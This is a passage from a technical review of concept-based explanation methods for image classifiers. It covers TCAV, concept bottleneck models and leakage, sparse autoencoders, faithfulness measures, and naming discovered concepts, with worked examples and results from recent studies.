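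The way the vector is computed may also contribute. A linear separator finds the direction that best tells two sets apart, which may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. For example, one activation might rise with both the concept and the brightness of the picture, and a second with brightness alone. The best separator is then proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation cancels the brightness. But adding the concept to a picture moves the activations along (1, 0). If the gradient of the logit is (1, 2), the derivative along the separator is negative (1 − 2 = −1), although adding the concept raises the logit.

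The analyst can avoid this error with a simpler vector, the average activations of the concept pictures minus those of the random pictures. Here that vector is (1, 0), as long as both sets are equally bright on average. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference of means for its TCAV scores and cites earlier findings that it is more stable under small disturbances.

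They mainly ask whether an image generator can supply the probe set. This would remove the most tedious step of the method, since a prompt can produce 200 pictures of "striped" in minutes. They took 41 everyday concepts, such as textures, materials and objects, and generated pictures of each with Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1. Then, in each of four classifiers, they compared the resulting vectors with those from real photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. These figures can't be compared with the 0.08 between the two real probe sets above, because the vectors were computed differently.

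Importance scores from real and generated pictures differed by about 0.04 on average, a large difference given that the average importance with real pictures was only about 0.07. The supplement to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* gives TCAV scores for each concept. For "spotted" and the class "dalmatian", the score was 0.94 with real pictures and 0.92 with pictures from Flux, but 0.42 with GPT-Image-1 and 0.39 with Stable Diffusion. An analyst who used GPT-Image-1 or Stable Diffusion would have concluded that spots do not help the classifiers recognise a dalmatian.

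Generated pictures also resemble each other too much. When Astolfi and colleagues computed two vectors for a concept from separate halves of its pictures, the two agreed better for generated pictures than for real ones, however many pictures they used. This makes generated probe sets look reliable in any test that measures only whether a vector is stable. They suggest fine-tuning the generator or starting from a few real examples. They have not yet tested specialised concepts, and a general image generator has probably learned from far fewer pictures of a rare retinal lesion than of spots. For now it is safer to use real photographs, or at least to compare generated pictures with real ones for concepts that have both.

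### Correlated concepts and the causal concept effect

Even a good probe set can't separate two concepts that nearly always occur together. Suppose a cat/dog classifier responds only to lighting, and gives an average "dog" probability of 0.9 to dark pictures and 0.3 to bright ones. Pupils widen in the dark, so 80% of the large-pupil pictures are dark, but only 20% of the small-pupil pictures. The average "dog" probability is then

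- large pupils: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- small pupils: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The difference of 0.36 comes entirely from the lighting. A vector trained on the same pictures would mix the two attributes and could give "large pupils" a high TCAV score.

The causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the confusion by definition:

effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

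Here f(x) is the classifier's output, E is the average over pictures, and do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the picture and changing nothing else. Widening the pupils without changing the light doesn't change this classifier's output, so the effect is 0. The "do" is difficult to carry out because it requires a generative model that can change the pupils alone, and a generator trained on the same photographs may also darken the picture when it widens the pupils.

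Astolfi and colleagues tried something close to this by asking GPT-Image-1 to remove a concept from pictures of a class, such as the grass, the roundness or the plastic from pictures of a golf ball. Larger drops in a concept's importance score after the edit tended to come with larger drops in the probability of the class, with a rank correlation of 0.66. So the scores track something that affects the output. But the correlation is far from perfect, and removing the roundness from a golf ball almost certainly changes other things about the ball.

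Choosing the comparison pictures more carefully is a partial remedy that needs no generator. Kim and colleagues train a relative vector, which separates a concept from a similar one, such as brown hair from black hair, instead of from random pictures. Likewise, an analyst could separate large pupils from small ones using only pictures taken in the same light, if there are enough of them.

### Building the concepts into the classifier

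In the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network, f, produces the concept scores, and a second part, g, computes the class from these scores alone. In a knee X-ray, for example, f might score the narrowing of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs, and g would turn the scores into a grade of osteoarthritis. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the training objective, which in simplified notation is to minimise

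L_Y(g(f(x)), y) + λ L_C(f(x), c)

where y is the true class, c the list of true concept labels, L_Y and L_C the penalties for wrong classes and wrong concepts, and λ the weight of the concepts.

There are three ways to train the two parts. Joint training minimises the whole sum at once. Sequential training first trains f to predict the concepts, then trains g to predict the class from f's scores. Independent training trains g on the true concept labels, so g receives predicted scores only when the model is in use. Joint training constrains the network least, which leaves the most room to improve class accuracy but also to misuse the concept scores.

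A bottleneck is attractive because a user can correct its concept scores. Suppose g computes the logit for "severe" as 3 × narrowing + 2 × spurs − 2.5, and f gives an X-ray scores of 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs. The logit is −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 48%. A radiologist who sees that the joint space is clearly narrowed can set the narrowing score to 1, which raises the logit to 2.3 and the probability to 91%. The radiologist could only have learned that narrowing tends to matter if they had used TCAV on a finished classifier instead.

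This requires concept labels for every training image, which few datasets have. Post-hoc bottleneck models avoid this requirement by combining the two approaches. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) describes the procedure, which starts with a trained network and computes a concept activation vector for each concept from about a hundred images with the concept and a hundred without it. Projecting an image's activations onto each vector gives a score for that concept, and a single new layer learns to predict the class from these scores. The original network is unchanged, but the new classifier is usually somewhat less accurate.

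In a typical recent version, a language model lists visual attributes for each class, a vision-language model scores every training image for each attribute, and the bottleneck learns from these scores instead of human labels. Similar shortcuts exist for classifiers that are already trained. Text2Concept, for example, learns a linear map between CLIP's features and the classifier's, so that a phrase can replace the concept pictures.

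Sinha and Zhang welcome the savings in labour, but automating the work adds two sources of error. First, the language model lists what people have written about cats, which may have little to do with what separates the cats from the dogs in a particular dataset. Second, the scores depend on how accurately the vision-language model matches each phrase to images. Wu, Witschey and colleagues found that this matching was poor for lung nodules on CT scans, even after specialised training. The earlier check on a labelled sample is therefore worth repeating for the attributes that matter most.

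### Leakage

An explanation from a bottleneck model can be incomplete even though g receives only the concept scores. Each score can take many values, and the network can use them to pass on information about things that are not on the concept list. Researchers call this leakage.

The objective above can reward f for encoding the species in its concept scores. Suppose two bird species have identical concept labels, including a red belly. From the labels alone, g can only guess between them, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per picture. If f instead gives "red belly" a score of 0.99 for one species and 0.95 for the other, the concept penalty is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for the first and −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the second, an average increase of about 0.02 over giving both 0.99. But g can then learn to tell the species apart, which removes nearly all of the 0.69. The total loss falls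 unless λ is above about 30, and even then the network could use a smaller gap. A user would see that both birds were scored as having red bellies, and wouldn't know that a difference in the second decimal place determined the predicted species.

Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. If g has learned to use small differences in a concept's score, a user who sets that score to exactly 1 erases the extra information they carry, and the prediction can get worse even though the concept is now right. Sinha and Zhang list unpredictable interventions among the main limitations of these models.

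According to their survey, joint training leaks substantially even when the concepts are explicitly decorrelated. Sequential training removes the incentive in the example, because f is no longer trained to improve g's predictions. But graded scores can still carry extra information by accident, for instance if f always gives slightly less confident scores for bellies in front of water. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 discards these fine differences, although the pattern of errors may still carry information about the class.

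Most of the proposed remedies carry the extra information outside the named concept scores. Some models add unnamed units beside the named concepts, and others give g information about the image through a side channel. Both reduce the incentive to encode extra information in the named scores, but the explanation then covers only part of the decision, so the designer should report how much accuracy remains when the unnamed units or side channel are turned off. Another group of models first separates the image into independent factors and then ties the concepts to some of them. Sinha and Zhang credit only four of the ten designs they compare with preventing leakage, and none of the ten has all six properties they look for.

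When true concept labels exist, a simple test is to train one copy of g on those labels and another on the predicted scores, then compare their accuracy on new images. If the copy trained on predicted scores is more accurate, the scores must contain information that the labels do not.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the picture

Sinha and Zhang cite an experiment in which bottleneck models still output values for a concept after the researchers masked the part of the image that contained it. Saliency maps for individual concepts also highlighted the background, although a score for "red belly", for example, should depend on the belly.

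Training labels can cause this directly. Training on CUB's species-level labels penalises a network for failing to report the colour of hidden legs, and the network can avoid the penalty only by recognising the species from the rest of the bird. It then derives the concept score from the class that the score was supposed to explain.

Aysel and colleagues propose two measures for the problem and apply them to a post-hoc bottleneck model with 112 concepts, trained on CUB. One of them, the concept existence metric, measures whether an image's labels include the concepts that contribute most to the prediction. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight for the class. The top concept was present in only 49.3% of the test images, and in 55.4% of those that the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

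Wrong labels in CUB can explain only part of this. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 84.3% of the images according to the same labels. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the ranking is calculated. A negative score multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so the absence of a white throat can properly count in favour of a redstart. The explanation should then read "no white throat", and listing only the names of the top concepts misleads the reader even if the model is right.

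The results on the concept location metric are harder to explain away. CUB records the centre of twelve body parts in each picture, and 89 of the 112 concepts belong to one of these parts. Aysel and colleagues drew a heatmap for each concept and checked whether its strongest region contained the centre of the corresponding part. The table compares their results for the top concept with those expected from a region of the same size placed at random.

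| Size of the region | Contains the right part | Random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the image | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59.0% | 50% |

The gain over chance is small, and some of it may arise because birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole bird. Aysel and colleagues expect an ordinary bottleneck model with labels for each image to do better, but they tested only the post-hoc kind. They also point out that success on these measures would show only that an explanation is free of an obvious fault, not that it is useful. Sinha and Zhang's list of remedies includes models that tie each concept to a typical image patch or to a detected part of the object.

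### Auditing concept outputs in retinal images

Medical datasets rarely include the location of every concept, but an auditor can hide parts of an image and see which concept outputs change. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) does this for retinal photographs, with two systems that report on three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One was MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other was a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about the three concepts. Neither made a diagnosis, so the audit covers the concept outputs but not how a classifier uses them.

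Mollapour and colleagues divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions and made 50 versions of each with different regions blacked out. They recorded how much each concept output changed and fitted a simpler model that predicts the change from which regions were hidden, giving more weight to versions close to the original. This simpler model accounted for 85% of the variation in MedSAM's outputs and 51% of the variation in the vision-language model's. These figures measure how predictable the outputs are under masking, not whether the outputs are correct.

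A second, more informative measure is the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence is hidden and how much the output changes. If the output depends on the concept, hiding more evidence should change it more. For the vision-language model's answers about blood vessels, this correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71 in all four photograph datasets. For its answers about lesions, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 and was never statistically significant. MedSAM's correlations were significant in only three of twelve combinations of concept and dataset under one of the two weighting schemes.

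Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs, which should make no difference. With a date, the explanation of the vision-language model's lesion output barely changed (overlap of 0.98 to 1.00). But this output had barely followed the lesion evidence, and an output that hardly depends on the image will also be stable, so the high overlap is not a reliable sign of quality. With the logo, MedSAM's explanations for blood vessels changed substantially (overlap of 0.25 to 0.43).

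The audit used only ten photographs from each dataset, and seven regions are very coarse for lesions that may be a few pixels wide. Black patches are also unlike anything in a normal retinal photograph, so the patches themselves may have caused some of the changes. Still, the results support testing each concept separately, because a system may be trustworthy on blood vessels but not on lesions.

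### Which concepts to list, and how many

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network recognises toilets and showers before it recognises the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear models to detect the concepts from a standard network's features. They measured success by average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted it to make scores for rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used probe set, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that these concepts are supposed to explain. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species.

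Individual explanations also relied on concepts that were harder to learn than the class being explained. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that counted most towards it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten scene classes at random and found at least one such concept among the top concepts for every class.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scenes, while only a linear model was trained to recognise the concepts, using features learned for another purpose. However, features from a scene network gave similar results. A classifier can also use a vague cue, such as white ceramic, without being able to detect toilets reliably, but then "toilet" is the wrong name for the cue. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend listing only concepts that are easier to learn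 than the class, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

Concept explanations are also limited by how well readers can use them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed each person ten pictures. Most participants marked which concepts from a list were present in each picture, then guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. Another group saw example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

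| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Network's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts, and they were no better at predicting the network's choice. Even the shortest list was barely better than the examples.

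Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the network more often. The most popular choice was 16, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, while only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contain at most 32 concepts. They base this limit on what people said they preferred. Nobody had to recognise 64 concepts in a picture, and recognition was already getting worse between 8 and 16. Specialists might accept longer lists, especially when debugging a model.

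A model with 112 concepts can still meet the limit if the display shows only those that contribute most to the logit for a given image. It should also state how much of the logit comes from the omitted concepts, because a hundred small contributions can together outweigh the ten shown.

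## Finding concepts in the activations and naming them afterwards

Without a list of concepts, an analyst can search the classifier's activations for patterns that recur across images, then try to identify what each pattern shows. The search returns directions in activation space and example images but no names, so those have to be added separately. The patterns may account for little of the classifier's output, and even a pattern that strongly affects the output can be given the wrong name.

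### Clustering pieces of pictures

Automatic Concept-based Explanations, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for concepts among segments of pictures. To explain the class "zebra", it proceeds as follows:

1. Cut a set of zebra pictures into segments at several scales.
2. Crop each segment, fill the space around it with a plain colour, enlarge it to the size the network expects and record its activations.
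3. Cluster the activations, so that segments the network represents similarly end up together, and discard outliers.
4. Treat each cluster as the example images of a concept and compute its TCAV score.

The basic clustering method, k-means, places a fixed number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each segment's activations to the nearest centre. The output is a set of clusters, such as pieces of striped flank or pieces of dry grass, with a score for each. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and 25 is common but arbitrary.

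In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues point out that enlarging the segments in the second step distorts their proportions and erases differences in size, and that the plain filling can itself affect the activations. Their method, HU-MCD, outlines the segments with a general segmentation model and passes a mask through the network along with the picture, so that later layers ignore values that depend only on the hidden area. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per picture.

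HU-MCD also represents a concept by several directions instead of one, so a concept can include things that look different from different sides, such as a wheel. It then splits the network's last activations into one part for each concept and a remainder. The contributions of these parts add up exactly to the logit, but the remainder has no visual meaning, so an exact sum does not show that the concepts explain much.

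### Factorising the activations

A factorisation finds concepts without cutting up the pictures. In many networks, a layer computes a set of activations for each location in the image. An analyst can stack the locations of many pictures into a table A, with one row per location and one column per activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables without negative entries:

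minimise ‖A − UV‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

Each row of V is a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present at each location. Concepts can add to each other but not cancel each other out, so they tend to correspond to parts of objects.

Suppose a cat picture has four locations, the layer has three activations, and the factorisation finds the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3):

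| Location | Activations | Strength of concept 1 | Strength of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the classifier averages each activation over the four locations and computes the "cat" logit as the first average plus the second minus the third, the logit is 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2. One unit of concept 1 adds 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 to the logit, and one unit of concept 2 adds 0 + 1 − 3 = −2. Their average strengths are 1 and 0.5, so concept 1 contributes 3 and concept 2 contributes −1, which again gives 2. The analyst can look up where in the picture each concept is strong, but the table doesn't show whether concept 1 stands for ears, fur or something without a name.

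Real activations don't split as cleanly as those in the example, and the result depends on the pictures used. The example has a unique solution only because some locations show one concept alone. If both concepts were present at every location, other pairs of directions would reproduce the activations just as well. If ears and whiskers always appear together in a set of cat pictures, the factorisation may therefore return a single concept for both.

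Two widely used methods of this kind are Invertible Concept-based Explanations and CRAFT. The first usually looks for 10 concepts per class, while CRAFT looks for 25 and can split a concept into sub-concepts. Neither method works where activations can be negative, as in vision transformers, a common type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can search for thousands of concepts at once and share them across all classes. It is a small network that rebuilds an image's activations a from a large dictionary of units, of which only a few may be active for any one image:

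z = σ(W_enc (a − b)), â = W_dec z + b

Here z lists how active each unit is, σ sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one unit. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_k z_k

where a larger λ forces more units to zero. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active units. For each image, the output is a short list of active units, each a candidate concept, which analysts usually inspect by looking at the images that activate it most.

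The dictionary can divide things in ways people would not. A unit for "striped belly" may split into one for stripes and one for bellies. A unit for birds may stay inactive for owls because another unit responds to them instead. Attributes that usually occur together may share a unit. Splitting is more likely with a larger dictionary, and merging with a smaller one.

All of these methods also require choosing a layer. A concept's contribution is easy to compute at the last layer before the logits, but some of the information may already be gone by then. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) trained medical classifiers on concepts from all twelve layers of DINOv3, a general image model. For skin lesions, middle layers did best, but layers at least four apart shared only 37% of their errors. Adding up the evidence from all layers raised the accuracy, averaged over classes, from 80.0% to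 86.1%. A search of a specialist classifier should therefore cover a middle layer as well as the last one.

### Do the concepts account for the output?

An explanation that listed only concept 1 in the cat example would imply a logit of 3 instead of 2. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of such gaps in 2020, which they called completeness:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

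If a classifier with ten classes is right 90% of the time and predictions from the concepts alone are right 74% of the time, completeness is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.8. To get predictions from the concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network that turns the concept scores back into activations, which then pass through the rest of the classifier.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that the extra network can perform much of the computation itself. Readers see a few concepts with importance scores, but not the roughly one million learned weights that connect them to the output. Another common test deletes the most important concepts and checks whether the output collapses. But setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and can create activations unlike any that real images produce. The classifier's output on such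 activations therefore reveals little about how it normally behaves.

Kumar and Ahuja instead use the simplest calculation that a reader could make from the explanation. For each class i, it multiplies the strength of each concept in the image, P_k, by the importance α_{i,k} that the explanation gives it, and adds up the results:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} P_k

This is the sum from the cat example, 1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. They convert these logits into probabilities p̂ and compare them with the classifier's own probabilities p:

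error = ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

The error is averaged over the test images and ranges from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The full measure, SURF, also includes the average absolute error of the logits.

Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF by applying it to three explanations of known quality. The first, a perfect explanation, used the weights of the classifier's last layer as concepts and importances. The second kept these concepts but had random importances, and the third had random concepts and importances. SURF gave errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883. An earlier measure, from Invertible Concept-based Explanations, gave the second explanation a perfect score because it does not use importances. The extra network of Yeh and colleagues, trained in its original way, reproduced the classifier's top class for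 97.6% of images when given random concepts, but for only 9.0% when given the perfect ones.

SURF was bound to pass the first of these checks, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form its formula assumes. It also barely distinguishes random importances from a fully random explanation. The controls are stronger evidence against the older measures than for SURF.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on a network that recognises about a hundred kinds of object, with five concepts per class.

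| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD, on which HU-MCD builds | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| Invertible Concept-based Explanations | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP, from Yeh and colleagues | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Five of the seven methods nearly always imply the right top class, but the probabilities they imply are far off. CRAFT's probabilities are hardly more accurate than those of the fully random explanation in the controls. On a network that estimates age from faces, the age implied by a sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average.

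Part of the error arises because CRAFT and several other methods find the concepts for "dog" using only dog pictures, while the measure also applies those concepts to cat pictures. Someone who only wants to know what raised a cat picture's "cat" logit can ignore these errors. But explaining why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog" requires both logits, so the poor scores are a reason for caution there.

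The measure can also help choose the number of concepts. As Kumar and Ahuja added concepts, the error for MCD and HU-MCD fell steadily and then levelled off, and the point where it levels off is a natural place to stop. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods improved little or got worse. SURF applies only to the last layer, because the path from an earlier layer to the logit is not a simple sum.

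### Building a classifier whose concepts add up

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts the discovered concepts inside the classifier, which removes the need for a separate measure. A sparse autoencoder sits at an intermediate layer, and the later layers receive only the activations it reconstructs, so the logit depends only on the concepts. FaCT is therefore a kind of concept bottleneck model that needs no list of concepts.

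The layers of FaCT are of a special type called B-cos. With the usual setting, one unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|

where cos(w, x) measures how well the input x lines up with w. For any given input the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs with nothing left over. This remains true when many such layers follow one another. Every logit is thus a sum of concept contributions, and every concept's activation is a sum of pixel contributions. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

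Exact contributions still don't predict what happens when a concept is removed, because the weights depend on the input. With w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The second input contributes nothing to this output, yet setting it to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. To find the effect of removing a concept, an analyst has to remove it and run the classifier again.

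Huang and colleagues also obtain an exact sum with DDxBasis, in which each of 144 concepts adds evidence to a class. The system sorts the concepts into four to six axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses, and this grouping does not change the total. One to three axes usually supply 80% of the evidence that favours the predicted diagnosis over the alternative, compared with 15 to 27 concepts without the grouping. Both FaCT and DDxBasis are new classifiers, so neither can explain one that a hospital already uses.

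### Testing discovered concepts against human labels

A concept can contribute to the logit without corresponding to anything people distinguish. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests for this correspondence in sparse autoencoders trained on two general image models, CLIP and DINOv2. It compares the images that activate each unit with human labels for bird attributes (CUB) and everyday objects (COCO).

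The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the unit's images that have the attribute, with recall, the share of the attribute's images that activate the unit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and a unit is active for 60 images, 45 of which have the striped belly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.45 and its F1 is 0.56. Adding a second unit that is active for 30 other images, all with striped bellies, raises precision to 0.83, recall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.79. Klotz and colleagues therefore allowed up to three units per attribute, and groups consistently matched the labels better than single units.

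They also ran the comparison on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. A large dictionary of random units will contain some that match an attribute by chance, so the untrained score is the proper baseline. Trained autoencoders clearly beat it but scored well below simple classifiers trained on the labels, so the activations contain much more information about these attributes than the units capture. Some good units may also have scored poorly because CUB's labels are often wrong, as described earlier.

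A match can still come from another attribute that tends to occur with the labelled one. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matched units switched on or off as expected. Units in trained autoencoders often did, but the score was nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations.

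With the variant that keeps the K most active units, enlarging the dictionary improved the match with bird labels up to 2,048 units, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. For birds, two of the four variants matched the labels best at 256 and 512 units, though pictures with many objects seem to need more.

Measures that use no human labels are a poor substitute for those that do. One popular score, the average similarity of the images that activate a unit, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from random activations. Another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead measure consistency by comparing the image regions that activate a concept and subtracting the value for random regions. This helps with concepts that existing labels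 omit, such as the mast of a ship or the white stripe on a dog's face, but it relies on DINOv2's features, so it could miss a specialist attribute that DINOv2 represents badly.

### Naming as a separate step

Names can come from captions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) cut images into a 4 × 4 grid and had a vision-language model describe each square. For five images that strongly activate a unit, a language model read the descriptions and the unit's activation in each square, then proposed what the unit responds to. It then used the proposal to predict the unit's activation in other images, half of them random. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

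Average scores for 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one combination reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carried information, but most of the proposed names were generic. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the units are easy to name.

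A low score may result from problems with the captions or the language model rather than with the unit. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their procedure with 16 people on only two units, which the model named "branches" and "water". The model did better than the average person on both, but the test is too small to show how often the procedure misses a concept that people would recognise.

Other methods skip the captions and match units directly to phrases through CLIP. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) shows that one phrase can match several units about equally well, and that the best match varies from image to image. Kuroki and Yamasaki also checked whether the image region assigned to a phrase coincided with the region that people had labelled. Two earlier methods had average hit rates of 20% and 11%. Their own method, which combines many units for each phrase, reached 25%, with 44%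 for whole objects but only 19% for object parts. An explanation usually needs parts and other attributes, since the class name already identifies the object.

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) choose the concept names before the search. A language model proposes 25 phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP scores how well each phrase matches each location in the pictures. These scores replace U in the factorisation above, so the method learns only V, the directions that best reconstruct the classifier's activations. For a new picture, it keeps V fixed and calculates the concept strengths from the picture's activations.

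The rebuilt activations led to the same predictions as the original ones for 500 ImageNet classes. Adding the top concepts back restored the predictions better than with three methods that leave their concepts unnamed, although one of these, FACE, did better when concepts were removed. Akash and colleagues also found that learning U freely, as in an ordinary factorisation, left accuracy unchanged but made results on the removal test much worse, so the language scores influence which directions the method finds. Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion apply to these tests too.

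This procedure names every concept, but the name can be wrong. If CLIP's score for "pointy ears" is high over the whole head, the direction learned for that phrase will represent heads. Like any method that uses a fixed list, this one can also credit the effect of an unlisted attribute to one of its 25 phrases.

### Names for specialist images

DDxBasis takes its names from a fixed list of clinical terms. A medical vision-language model scores how well each term fits the images at each end of an axis. Huang and colleagues compare images with the same diagnosis, so that the name describes a finding and not the disease. They keep a term only if the difference in its scores between the two ends is statistically significant and recurs in new images.

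Even with these precautions, some axes match no known term. Huang and colleagues warn that an axis may not correspond to a single clinical variable, and clinicians have not yet checked the names without knowing the model's answer. For skin lesions, dermatologists had marked five structures in a separate set of images, and four of the five axis names that could be checked against these marks agreed with them.

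A name can also change with the images used to find it. One axis of the chest X-ray classifier mostly followed whether the beam had passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back. Staff often take front-to-back films at the bedside of sicker patients, so beam direction is a shortcut. When Huang and colleagues looked only at back-to-front films, the same axis was named "hyperinflation" (overfilled lungs). An analyst who had started with those films would have reported a plausible clinical finding and missed the shortcut.

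The naming model may not have learned the terms. MedSigLIP, the model that DDxBasis uses outside dermatology, could recognize only 4 of 30 terms for the shape and structure of bone-marrow cells. A concept bottleneck built on its scores classified these cells worse than a simple linear classifier on DINOv3's activations (50.6% against 59.4%). On chest X-rays, the same type of bottleneck did better than the linear classifier. When Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on most of the melanoma pictures in the training data, MedSigLIP also named this artificial shortcut correctly, ranking "a green dot" above every clinical term. A model that names conspicuous objects or X-ray findings well may therefore still fail to name cell textures.

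Recent general-purpose models also have trouble with fine detail. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model from OpenAI, different kinds of information about a unit and asked which of two similar images activates the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The ranges below cover autoencoders for two image models.

| Information about the unit | Birds and cars (three datasets) | ImageNet |
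|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| Images with high activation | 61–67% | 72–75% |
| Images with high and low activation | 68–73% | 74–77% |
| The same, plus edited images | 69–75% | 74–76% |

GPT-5.6-Terra did worse with the descriptions than with the high-activation images, even though it had written the descriptions from those images itself. Adding low-activation images helped far more than adding edits. These results are for birds, cars and everyday objects, and for a model instead of human viewers. Descriptions are unlikely to be better for retinal or cell images, where there are fewer captions to learn from.

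### When a concept has no name

An unnamed concept is worth keeping if it is consistent and affects the output. A consistent concept should reappear when the search is repeated from a different random starting point. When Huang and colleagues trained their axes without a term that ties repeated runs together, the typical axis still had a correlation of 0.84 with its counterpart in another run, but the worst had only 0.19. The concept should also activate for similar-looking regions in images not used in the search.

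The next step is to compare the concept's activation with everything recorded about the images, such as the device, the hospital, the date and the position of the patient. Huang and colleagues found the direction of the X-ray beam this way. The comparison needs no visual description, and it can expose a shortcut that nobody would recognise by eye.

If no recorded variable explains the concept, the report can call it "concept 17" and show pictures with high and low activation, matched as closely as possible in other respects. Edited images can narrow the meaning further. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the pictures suggested pale tail feathers, a certain tail pose or a bird in flight, and strengthening the unit turned the tail white. Such edits need checking, because when Gu and colleagues fed edited images back into the network, the unit had changed in the intended direction only 64%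 of the time. A matching test can then show whether people recognise the concept, but not whether it helps them more than a simple display of example images would. A later section describes that comparison.

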